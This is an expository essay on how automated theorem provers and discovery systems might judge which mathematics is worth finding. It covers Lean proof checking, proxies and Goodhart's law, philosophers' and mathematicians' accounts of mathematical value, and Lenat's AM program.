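# Specifying What Makes Mathematics Worth Discovering for Automated Theorem Provers

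## What a proof checker leaves undecided

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s, and for most of that time people have chosen the statements to prove. A smaller line of work has tried to automate that choice too, with programs that invent definitions, propose conjectures and keep the results that seem worth keeping. Such a program needs a measure of worth. Logic does not supply one, so its builders must, through hand-written rules, numerical scores, training or, more recently, evaluations by a language model.

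Mathematics starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof, such as the principle that two sets with the same members are the same set. A definition names a kind of object. For example, a prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone proposes before anyone has proved or refuted it. It becomes a theorem once someone derives it from the axioms using the rules of logic, and that derivation is its proof.

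### Formal proofs, Lean and Mathlib

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof includes every step, whereas a journal proof skips most of them and relies on a trained reader to fill them in. There are so many steps that in practice a computer program, called a proof checker, checks them.

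Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean is also a programming language. A person or an AI system writes definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a small component called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared formal library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics. Anyone can cite a result from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

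Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The theorem was the last remaining item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).

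### What a checker certifies

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a checker can establish. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how evenly the primes are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's Claude models, released a proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. No human has read the 17 million lines, as Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean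 anymore to be a human mathematician?*

Each of the four checks guards against a real error. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to catch such errors, and bigger theorems give them more to read. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups.

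The formal theorem sometimes differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. The written proof can also differ from the formal one, in which case the Lean code can establish the theorem without supporting the written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two do not correspond.

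Proof checkers also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean's kernel and an outdated version of a second, independent checker both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report, to a missing check. Lean now ships with several extra kernels. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), one of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency that assumes only that set theory is consistent.

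The technical gaps are closing fast, and a careful reader can now be about as sure of a checked theorem as of anything in mathematics. But the check shows only that a particular sentence follows from the axioms. It doesn't measure how much the theorem matters, so the kernel would give the same output for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as for a proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it." Its example is a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions, which an AI from the company Math, Inc. formalised while a human team was still working on it. The team tried to clean up the generated code, but found it easier to throw it away and write the formalisation properly, with AI help. A proof checker would accept both versions, since both prove the theorem, but the team also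 cared whether other people could build on the result.

### Why truth cannot guide the search

One way to try to do without a measure of worth is to have a program derive everything and let people pick through the output. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built one of the first theorem-proving programs, described this procedure in 1957 and named it the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the British Museum. The program starts with the axioms, which count as one-step proofs. It then applies every rule of inference in every permitted way to get the next set of proofs, discards duplicates, and repeats. Given unlimited time, it reaches every theorem, and it never produces a falsehood if the axioms are true. Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted it with their own program, which used rules of thumb to avoid most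 of the search.

How quickly the output gets out of hand is easy to work out from an example in Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Start with k true statements. In each round, take every pair of statements from the round before and join them with "and". Ignoring small factors, such as whether "A and B" differs from "B and A", the counts run

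k, k², k⁴, k⁸, …

and reach k^(2^j) after j rounds. Ten statements become 100, then 10,000, then 10⁸, then 10¹⁶, and after the fifth round 10³². A machine that printed a billion of these a second would need more than 200,000 times the present age of the universe to finish the list. Every line on it would be true, and every line would pass the checker.

The program could delete redundant sentences from the list, and in this toy case that works. Ten statements have only 1,023 non-empty selections (2¹⁰ − 1), so the 10³² sentences express at most 1,023 different claims, none of which adds anything to the original ten. Outside this case, "redundant" is harder to define. If it means "follows from what we have already accepted", then every theorem is redundant, because every theorem follows from the axioms. If it means "follows *easily*", somebody has to specify how easily, and the program is then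 using a measure of something other than truth.

Barkeshli and colleagues take the second approach and count a theorem as new when it cannot easily be proved from current knowledge. This excludes the chains of "and" but still admits pointless statements that are hard to prove. For example, proving that some very remote decimal digit of π is a 7 might take an enormous computation, and hardly anybody would want the result.

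### Where judgement enters a discovery system

A discovery system here means a program that chooses its own definitions or conjectures. It repeats five steps: define, conjecture, prove or refute, select, and store. Suppose such a system starts with the whole numbers and division.

The system first defines something, such as the number of divisors of n, which is six for n = 12 (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). A checker can confirm that this definition makes sense, but it would also confirm "the number of divisors of n that end in a 7". The system still has to choose between them. That choice is open even for experts. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of mathematics, and that human values govern which ones people choose.

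Next, the conjecturer, the part of the system that proposes statements, works from a table of values. It might conjecture that the number of divisors of n is odd exactly when n is a perfect square. The same table also supports "every number has at least one divisor" and "12 has six divisors", so the system must again select which statements are worth pursuing.

The system next tries to prove or refute its conjectures, and this is the only step whose outcome depends on what is true. The prover finds that divisors come in pairs, d with n/d, and that a divisor pairs with itself only when n is a square, which settles the first conjecture. Another conjecture, that a larger number never has fewer divisors, fails at once because 4 has three divisors and 5 has two. Even in this step, the system needs judgement to choose which conjecture to try first, how much computing time to give it, and whether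 to repair or drop a conjecture that has been refuted.

The system then selects among its proposals. Barkeshli and colleagues, in a list of criteria for automated discovery, require it to pick out a small number as its discoveries and to give reasons for the choice. Finally, it stores these discoveries in a library, which the next round builds on. Mistakes of taste probably do the most harm at this point, because a pointless definition in the library leads to more pointless conjectures.

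*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing on harder material with a working system. Its language-model agent generates examples, trains small models to find patterns in them, turns the patterns into conjectures, searches for counterexamples and attempts proofs. People supply the objective at the start. One objective was to work out when certain whole numbers from geometry are zero. A standard test can detect zeros by looking at a few dimensions at a time, and the agent kept searching for zeros that would need five dimensions, then six, then seven. The researchers then directed it towards a single construction covering every case from five up, which led to a theorem that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for the test to detect every zero. A proof checker would have had no grounds to reject the case-by-case search, since each case, once proved, would have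 been a true result.

### Value specification, proxies and Goodhart's law

AI safety researchers use the term "value specification" for the general problem of stating or teaching an objective so that pursuing it yields what people want. Formal mathematics is an unusually clean place to study this problem. In most fields, a system can have wrong facts, wrong aims, or both, and it is hard to tell which caused a bad output. In formal mathematics, the proof checker catches factual errors, so a bad output that passes is almost always the result of a wrong aim.

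Nobody has a formula for "a theorem worth having", so builders use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the value they want. One example is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement, the idea being that a theorem with a short statement and a long proof is often substantial. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), most current systems rely on a single proxy or on a language model's opinion, and each has obvious counterexamples when used alone.

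Counterexamples to a proxy matter more once a program optimises for it. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it hard. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. People pick a proxy because it agrees with their judgement on the cases they have seen, but an optimiser searches for high scores everywhere, including where that agreement fails. It fails for the remote digit of π, where the statement is short and the proof could be gigantic, so the result would score very well on the ratio of proof length to statement length.

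### AI mathematics in late 2026

This question now matters in practice because proof is no longer the main obstacle. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel counted about three famous problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, all without AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. Besides resolving the Riemann hypothesis, AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May and the Jacobian conjecture in July. In November it proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. But people had posed nearly all of these questions, most of them decades earlier. Gangloff notes that the AI results of 2026 pursued fixed objectives within a largely fixed set of concepts, and Pagel describes a division of labour in which the mathematician frames the question and guides the work. Zeng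 and colleagues expect good conjectures to become the scarce resource as proofs become abundant.

One partial exception dates from October 2025, when a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, to look for pairs of permutations that score high on a particular measure of complexity. According to Quanta Magazine, it wrote a program of about 50 lines. Jordan Ellenberg, a member of the group, realised that the program shrinks to about five lines when the number of permuted items is a power of 2. When the group worked out what those lines were doing, they found large higher-dimensional cubes inside a structure that people had studied for 50 years. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for cubes. It scored its programs only on the complexity measure, and the mathematicians recognised that the cubes were the interesting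 part.

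## Deciding what counts as valuable mathematics

Jordan Ellenberg's group could pick the cubes out of AlphaEvolve's program because its members already had a sense of what was worth noticing. Mathematicians have tried to put that sense into words for more than a century, and philosophers have worked on parts of it. Almost none of them were writing for machines, so a designer has to work out what each account of what makes mathematics valuable implies a program should prefer.

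### Selection, connection and depth

In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described mathematical creation as a problem of selection. Anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, he wrote, but most of the combinations would have no interest (reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles, *Henri Poincaré*). He added that a good mathematician does not sort through the bad combinations, because they never come to mind. He compared the inventor to an examiner who only sees candidates who have passed an earlier exam (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012). Poincaré thought that mathematicians make this first selection unconsciously, guided by a feeling for elegance. The combinations selected this way tend to connect facts that people had long known but thought unrelated.

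Poincaré's account suggests building taste into the conjecturer instead of filtering its output afterwards. It also suggests rewarding statements that link distant fields, a property that a program can at least estimate. But the account depends mostly on a feeling for elegance, and Poincaré does not explain how to give that feeling to something that lacks it.

The number theorist G. H. Hardy came closer to a definition in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He called beauty the first test of mathematics, but thought it was not enough. A chess problem, he argued, is genuine mathematics and can be beautiful, yet it is trivial. The best mathematics is also "serious", meaning that it connects significant ideas. Hardy considered an idea significant if it connects naturally with many other ideas. He thought such ideas need generality and depth, but admitted that he could define neither precisely.

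His negative examples are more helpful. The only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their reversals are 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089). Apart from 1, only four numbers equal the sum of the cubes of their digits: 153, 370, 371 and 407. A discovery system could easily find both facts, and they would seem valuable because they are short, exact and a little surprising. Hardy complained that neither the statements nor the proofs lead to further mathematics. In contrast, the ancient proof that √2 is not a fraction extends with little change to √3, √5 and many other numbers. He also warned against rewarding generality without limit, since a property that too many objects share is rarely exciting.

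Hardy used "depth" to mean something like distance below the surface. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with whole numbers near the top. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is important but not very deep, because its proof needs only divisibility. The prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given large number, is much deeper, because mathematicians had to go beyond whole numbers and use the theory of functions to get that estimate. Hardy also distinguished depth from difficulty. He thought many theorems about whole-number solutions of equations were superficial even though they were hard to prove.

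The obvious way to express mathematical value in a form a program can use is through a dependency graph, which records the results each proof uses. A program could reward results that many later proofs use, or results whose proofs depend on long chains of earlier results. Hardy would probably have objected that the number of later uses is only a proxy for value. He wrote that a theorem's consequences are only evidence of its seriousness, just as Shakespeare's influence on English is not what made him a better poet than Otway.

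The philosopher Penelope Maddy gives depth a larger role in *Defending the Axioms* (2011). She uses the word broadly, to cover fruitfulness and importance as well as Hardy's layers, and argues that set theorists are right to adopt new axioms when they lead to deep mathematics. In her view, people choose which concepts to try but not which ones turn out to be deep. A program would then have something real to look for, but no way to recognise it in advance.

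### Usefulness and contact with the outside world

Hardy excluded practical use from his account of mathematical value. He thought Euclid's theorem had none, because the roughly 50 million primes below a billion are enough for any engineer. But RSA encryption, which dates from 1977, multiplies two secret primes, each more than 300 digits long in a standard 2048-bit key, and it depends on there being plenty of primes that size. A program that screened theorems for usefulness in 1940 would have rejected much of the number theory behind RSA.

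The physicist Eugene Wigner argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960) that mathematicians choose many of their concepts for the clever arguments they allow, and that physicists later find these concepts fit nature remarkably well. Nothing in everyday experience suggests complex numbers, for instance, but physicists use them to state the laws of quantum mechanics. So usefulness is part of mathematical value, but it often becomes apparent too late to guide the search. It also depends on the user. According to Gangloff, scientists value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict, while pure mathematicians ask whether a result belongs in the framework from which the rest can be rebuilt.

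John von Neumann had the opposite worry, about mathematics that never returns to its sources. In *The Mathematician* (1947) he argued that mathematical ideas start from experience and then develop under largely aesthetic standards. He thought that the further a subject gets from its source, the more likely it is to develop in whatever direction is easiest, split into insignificant branches and become a mass of detail. This could be avoided if neighbouring subjects kept it in touch with experience, or if people with unusually good taste guided it. Otherwise, the only cure he saw was fresh ideas from outside.

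This warning probably applies more directly to discovery systems than the other older ones do. Such a system builds on its own output, and an optimiser follows the line of least resistance by design. Its builders could keep supplying it with problems from physics, computing or distant parts of mathematics. They could also track what share of its new results only refine its own earlier ones, and treat a rise as a sign of trouble.

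### Understanding as the product

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) argues that mathematical work succeeds when it helps people understand mathematics and think more clearly about it, and he rejects the idea that theorems are what mathematicians produce. William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medalist, was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget this context when they quote him. Thurston describes newcomers to computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want the list. He sees a similar desire for understanding in the controversy over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang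 Haken proved it with a massive computation, and in Thurston's view people wanted a proof they could understand, though few doubted the result.

Thurston also describes a case in which proving theorems quickly seems to have harmed a field. As a young mathematician, he settled major questions about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, although many interesting and approachable questions remained. Thurston blames his papers, which were hard for outsiders to read, and the shortage of credit left for anyone else. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls a smaller case, in which he announced his best theorem on a conference slide without writing up a proof, which removed the incentive for anyone else to write one. These are two people's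 memories, but they suggest that a machine could add theorems to a field while reducing the number of people who understand it.

In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn (1994) answered that Thurston was describing the kind of understanding a teacher might want to instil, and that he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling and reliable written proofs. This was a serious objection at the time, but proof checkers now solve most of the reliability problem, which makes Thurston's question harder to set aside.

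Understanding is hard to specify because it is in people's heads. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and the best straight-line approximation to a function. The differences between them start to disappear when someone turns them into formal definitions. A formal library could therefore hold a single entry for all seven, and a program could not recover the other six from the code. Measuring understanding directly would require testing readers, for example by asking them to adapt an argument to a new problem.

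Philosophers have worked on the narrower question of why some proofs explain a theorem while others only establish it. Poincaré had already observed that most people who want to understand a proof want to know why its steps come in that order, as well as whether each step is correct.

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property of something in the theorem, so that changing the object changes the result correspondingly. The proof that √2 is irrational is an example. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² = 2b². Every prime appears an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². This is impossible, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. The same argument works for 3 and 5 but fails for 4, as it should, because √4 is a whole number. A program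 could run this test by varying the objects in a proof and recording whether the argument still works.

Philip Kitcher treated explanation as a property of a whole body of arguments, which explains well when it uses a few patterns of reasoning to reach many conclusions. His idea is close to compression, and it means that a proof's explanatory value cannot be scored in isolation.

Marc Lange (2014) discusses an example that makes the contrast easy to see. On a calculator keypad, take any row, column or diagonal of the digits 1 to 9, type its three digits in either direction, and then type them again backwards. All sixteen numbers that result, such as 123321 and 753357, are divisible by 37. Sixteen divisions prove this, but they leave it looking like a coincidence. Now write the three digits as a, a + d and a + 2d, which covers every case because the digits along any such line are evenly spaced.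 The six-digit number is

111111a + 12210d = 1221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. A checker would accept either proof. Lange's diagnosis is that people notice a striking uniformity in the result, and the second proof traces it to a uniformity in the set-up. This makes explanation depend partly on what strikes people, so a program would need some model of its readers as well as of the proof.

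In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty* (1997), Gian-Carlo Rota argued that mathematicians call a theorem beautiful when they really mean that it is enlightening, and that they avoid saying so because enlightenment comes in degrees and is hard to formalize. If he is right, a program that treats beauty as a goal separate from understanding is aiming at the wrong thing.

### What makes a definition good

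In his book, Hardy ranks explaining mathematics well below creating it, calling explanation "work for second-rate minds." Bessis quotes this line as typical of a profession that also gives no credit for definitions. Bessis's second-best theorem was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, which he considers the real innovation. But definitions are harder to judge than theorems because they are neither true nor false.

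The philosopher Jamie Tappenden (2008) asks what makes some definitions natural and others merely convenient. One of his examples is the word "prime". The usual definition is that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. Another is that whenever a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. For whole numbers greater than 1 the two definitions pick out exactly the same numbers. Now allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Here

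6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5),

and none of these four factors breaks down any further. But 2 divides the product on the right without dividing either of its factors, so it satisfies the first definition and fails the second. Mathematicians kept the word "prime" for the second property, because it is the one that makes theorems about factorisation carry over. A program that had only ever looked at ordinary whole numbers would have had little reason to prefer it.

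Tappenden also discusses the Legendre symbol, whose definition looks like an artificial combination of three cases. For an odd prime p, the symbol of a number a is 0 if p divides a, 1 if a leaves the same nonzero remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 otherwise. The symbol allows a central law of number theory to be stated very briefly, and later mathematicians extended it far beyond its original setting. Tappenden takes this kind of fruitfulness as evidence that a definition has captured something real. That evidence took generations to accumulate, so a discovery system would do better to keep its definitions provisionally and judge them by use, as Gangloff recommends.

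### Several qualities at once

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers doubted that mathematicians share a single aim. Some, he wrote, want to understand mathematics in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand mathematics better. The second group, the theory-builders, tend to look down on combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, because its theorems do not build into a grand structure. Gowers replied that the structure of combinatorics lies in general methods, which do not appear in the statements of its theorems.

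He used a result that Paul Erdős published in 1947. Among any six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Erdős showed that 1,024 people are not enough to guarantee a group of 20 who all know each other or are all strangers. If a coin toss decides whether each pair of the 1,024 know each other, the average number of such groups is below one, so at least one set of tosses produces none. Few people need this bound, but many have used the method of choosing at random. A dependency graph would miss most of that influence, since mathematicians can reuse the idea without citing the theorem.

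*What is good mathematics?* (Tao, 2007) goes further and gives an open-ended list of 21 qualities, among them insight, taste, rigour, usefulness and good exposition. Terence Tao, also a Fields medalist, sees no natural way to rank them, and thinks that what a field needs depends on its current state. He describes five ways in which a field can decline by pursuing one or two qualities at the expense of the rest. It can pile up refinements for their own sake, make astounding conjectures that nobody can approach, solve unrelated problems by unrelated tricks, keep recasting old results in more technical language, or keep finding shorter proofs of the classics. Tao was writing about people, but it is easy to imagine a badly chosen reward producing each of these results, such as a reward for generality, boldness, problems solved, unification or brevity.

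His main example is Szemerédi's theorem. An arithmetic progression is an evenly spaced list of numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. According to the theorem, any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured it while trying to improve an older result. Klaus Roth proved the case of length three, and Endre Szemerédi proved the rest by an intricate argument about finite structures. Hillel Furstenberg then gave another proof using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Later proofs used Fourier analysis and hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.

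A system that rewarded only new truths would not have rewarded the last three of the four proofs of Szemerédi's theorem. Szemerédi's own proof contained a lemma about large networks that was useful in many other subjects, Furstenberg's methods led to further theorems that had no elementary proof when Tao wrote, and Gowers's Fourier proof gave much better numerical bounds. None of the four proofs could handle the primes, which become too sparse. Ben Green and Tao then combined ideas from several of them to show that the primes also contain arithmetic progressions of every finite length. They also needed a construction from a paper that Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had retracted because of an unrelated error, which Goldston and Yıldırım later repaired. Tao concludes that work can be valuable before all of it is correct.

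He concludes that the value of a result lies partly in how it fits into a larger story, which is hard to see without hindsight. He also notices that work with one good quality tends to lead to work with other good qualities, and tentatively conjectures that a universal notion of quality may underlie the list. A training reward based on this view would have to credit earlier results for the later ones they led to, perhaps after a very long delay.

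In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. Using factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, they found four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. "Simple" belonged at the low end of intricacy and was almost entirely unrelated to "beautiful". These ratings therefore do not support a designer's use of brevity as a measure of a proof's beauty. Because the participants rated different proofs, the study shows how mathematicians use the words but not whether they agree about a particular proof. A later study by the same researchers found wide disagreement about a single proof.

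### Euclid's theorem and the 10,000th prime

We can compare these accounts by asking how each would judge Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must all be missing from the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509, which gives two new primes.

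By comparison, the last line of Thurston's printout gives the 10,000th prime as 104,729. One can prove this by hand by writing out the numbers from 2 to 104,729, crossing out the larger multiples of each of the 66 primes below 324, and counting what is left. Like the remote digit of π, this result would score very well on the ratio of proof length to statement length. Gangloff makes the same point by comparing Euclid's few lines with a routine calculation.

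Nearly all the accounts above favour Euclid's theorem over the computation, for different reasons. Hardy would have found no significant idea in the computation, and Thurston would have found no understanding in it. On Lange's account, the computation has no striking feature to explain. Steiner's account also excludes it, but a crude version of his test might admit it, because the same procedure still works when 10,000 is replaced with 10,001. Judging by usefulness can even reverse the ranking, since someone setting up an encryption key needs particular large primes, which Euclid's theorem alone does not supply.

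The accounts disagree more when the theorem stays the same and the proof changes. In 1737 Leonhard Euler found another proof that there are infinitely many primes. Because every number factors into primes in exactly one way, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … equals the product of 1/(1 − 1/p) over all primes p. The sum grows without limit, but the product would be finite if there were only finitely many primes, so there must be infinitely many. Hardy praised economy and simple tools, and by those standards Euclid's proof is better. A novelty filter would reject Euler's proof because the theorem was already 2,000 years old. But the proof connects whole numbers with infinite series, and Poincaré valued such connections. It also began a story of the kind Tao describes, since raising each n in the sum to a power s gives the function in the Riemann hypothesis. A system that already had Euclid's proof and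 stored only one proof per theorem would leave out the most valuable part of Euler's work.

### Where the value comes from

The accounts also differ on whether mathematical value is objective. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a theorem's importance could come from the structure of everything provable from the axioms, from the structure of the part that people have explored, or from human reasons, social or otherwise.

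The best argument that mathematical value lies in the structure of everything provable is probably Maddy's. Although people chose to study groups, which are systems of symmetries, they did not choose how much mathematics would follow from the idea. Tao's observation that one kind of good work tends to produce others also fits this view. If this view is correct, the right specification is a formula that a program can compute from proofs, without data about people's preferences, and a system that starts from bare axioms should reach recognisable mathematics. However, there are many systems of axioms. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the same statement can have proofs of very different lengths in two systems, and in some cases the gap grows faster than any computable function. A theorem that looks central or efficient in one system may therefore not look so in another.

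Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* that what is interesting depends on what people have already explored. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to extend the formula for quadratic equations to higher degrees. Proving that no such formula exists from degree five on required new concepts, including groups acting on the solutions of an equation, and these concepts probably mattered more than the theorem. Barkeshli and colleagues compare this dependence on history with biological evolution, which is constrained by natural laws but also shaped by chance events. They also argue that no program can compute the shortest of all possible proofs of a theorem, but it can compute the shortest within a finite explored region. A usable score therefore depends on what has been explored so far, and a system should recompute it as the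 library grows. The risk is that early accidents, such as which definitions were added first, then steer everything that comes later.

The argument for human interests is that a theorem's structural features don't by themselves make it valuable. A theorem may shorten a thousand proofs, but that is a reason to prefer it only if somebody wants those proofs. Thurston took a strong version of this view. In a 2010 post quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians". Barkeshli and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They write that if nothing in the structure picks out human mathematics, then mathematics is more like art or engineering, and an AI system would have to understand people before it could discover any. The specification would then have to come from people's choices and change with them,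 so it would also copy their fashions. For example, a system trained on geometers' choices of topic just after the exodus from foliations would have learned to avoid the subject, although by Thurston's account there was plenty left to find.

Agreement among mathematicians cannot settle which mathematics is valuable, because mathematicians share an education. Gangloff calls such agreement intersubjective, and counts it as more objective the further it extends across communities and over time. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that would only partly remove the influence of this education. Two teams of mathematicians who cannot communicate are each given an oracle that answers any mathematical question, and the question is whether they would develop similar mathematics. Discovery systems trained without human mathematics could provide a cleaner test, because they would not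 share that education. If independent systems kept arriving at primes and groups, a formula for value based on structure would look much more promising. If they developed different mathematics, their designers would have to decide whose interests the systems should serve.

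## Writing value as rules: AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, tried to describe good mathematics for a machine, whereas Hardy, Thurston and Tao had described it for other people. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) presents a program of the same name that started with simple ideas about sets and chose which new concepts to define and study. Its sole aim was to "maximize the interestingness level of the activities it performs", not to reach a particular theorem, so its direction depended on Lenat's rules for what was interesting. AM tested conjectures on examples and kept the ones that passed, but it could not prove them.

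### How AM chose its next task

AM began with 115 concepts, including sets, lists, equality and the composition of two operations (doing one and then the other), but not numbers. It stored each concept as a frame, a kind of form with about 25 slots for things such as its definition, examples, generalisations and conjectures. One slot held the concept's worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. Most slots started blank, and AM worked by picking one slot of one concept and trying to fill it in.

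Lenat wrote 242 rules of thumb, or heuristics, for doing this. Each gives a condition under which AM should fill in a slot, create a new concept or propose a task for later. For example, if things hardly ever pass some test, one rule has AM propose looking for a looser version, which might be more interesting. In Lenat's illustration, AM compares 244 random pairs of lists and finds only two equal pairs, so it proposes generalising list equality. The rule sets the rating of the reason for this task at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which is 3 × 242/2 = 363.

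The proposed tasks went on an agenda. Several rules could propose the same task for different reasons, each with its own rating R, and AM combined them with this formula:

priority = [√(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000] × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Here A, F and C are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept, and the first factor cannot exceed 1. As an example, Lenat calculates the priority of checking the examples of primes. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a first factor of 0.648. The action is worth 100, the slot 700 and the concept 800, so the second factor is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630, and the priority is 408. AM always ran the task with the highest priority and allowed it roughly one second of computing time for every ten points.

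Lenat calls this formula an ad hoc guess that he never needed to change, and his experiments suggest that its details mattered little. When he reset the worth of all 115 starting concepts to 200, AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long. Choosing at random from the top 20 tasks also slowed AM about threefold, and the sequence of tasks looked much less sensible.

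Other changes did more damage. When Lenat ignored the ratings and counted reasons instead, tasks with several poor reasons ranked above tasks with one good one, and AM never checked its examples. When he deleted the concept of equality, AM never found numbers and spent its time on dull facts about different kinds of lists. So the judgement about what was worth exploring came mostly from the individual rules, with their hand-written ratings, and from the choice of starting concepts, rather than from the weights in the formula.

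### What the rules counted as interesting

Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000), in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compare AM with four later discovery programs, including their own, HR. They paraphrase several of its rules for rating concepts:

- A concept is interesting if there are interesting conjectures about it.
- A concept is dull if several attempts have turned up few examples.
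- A concept is more interesting if AM has reached it in more than one way.
- A composition of two operations is interesting if it has an interesting property that neither operation has alone.

Other rules in Lenat's thesis rate conjectures and analogies. Under these rules, a conjecture that something exists is interesting if it gives no method for finding it, and an analogy with a small flaw is more interesting than a perfect one.

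A related rule shows why Lenat preferred flawed analogies. If two concepts are strongly analogous and a conjecture holds for one but fails for the other, AM should collect the exceptions. For example, AM had noticed that addition and multiplication behave alike. Every number greater than 1 is the sum of two smaller positive numbers, but not every such number is the product of two smaller ones. The exceptions are the primes. AM had already found the primes by another route, and Lenat had not expected it to reach them this way.

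Another sensible-sounding rule went wrong when AM used it to define "interesting sets". It rates a set as interesting if every pair of its members satisfies the same rarely satisfied test, since numbers that all share an unusual relationship might be worth studying. The definition included every set with a single member, because the only pair is that member with itself, and equality is a rare relationship. It also included the empty set, which has no pairs to fail the test.

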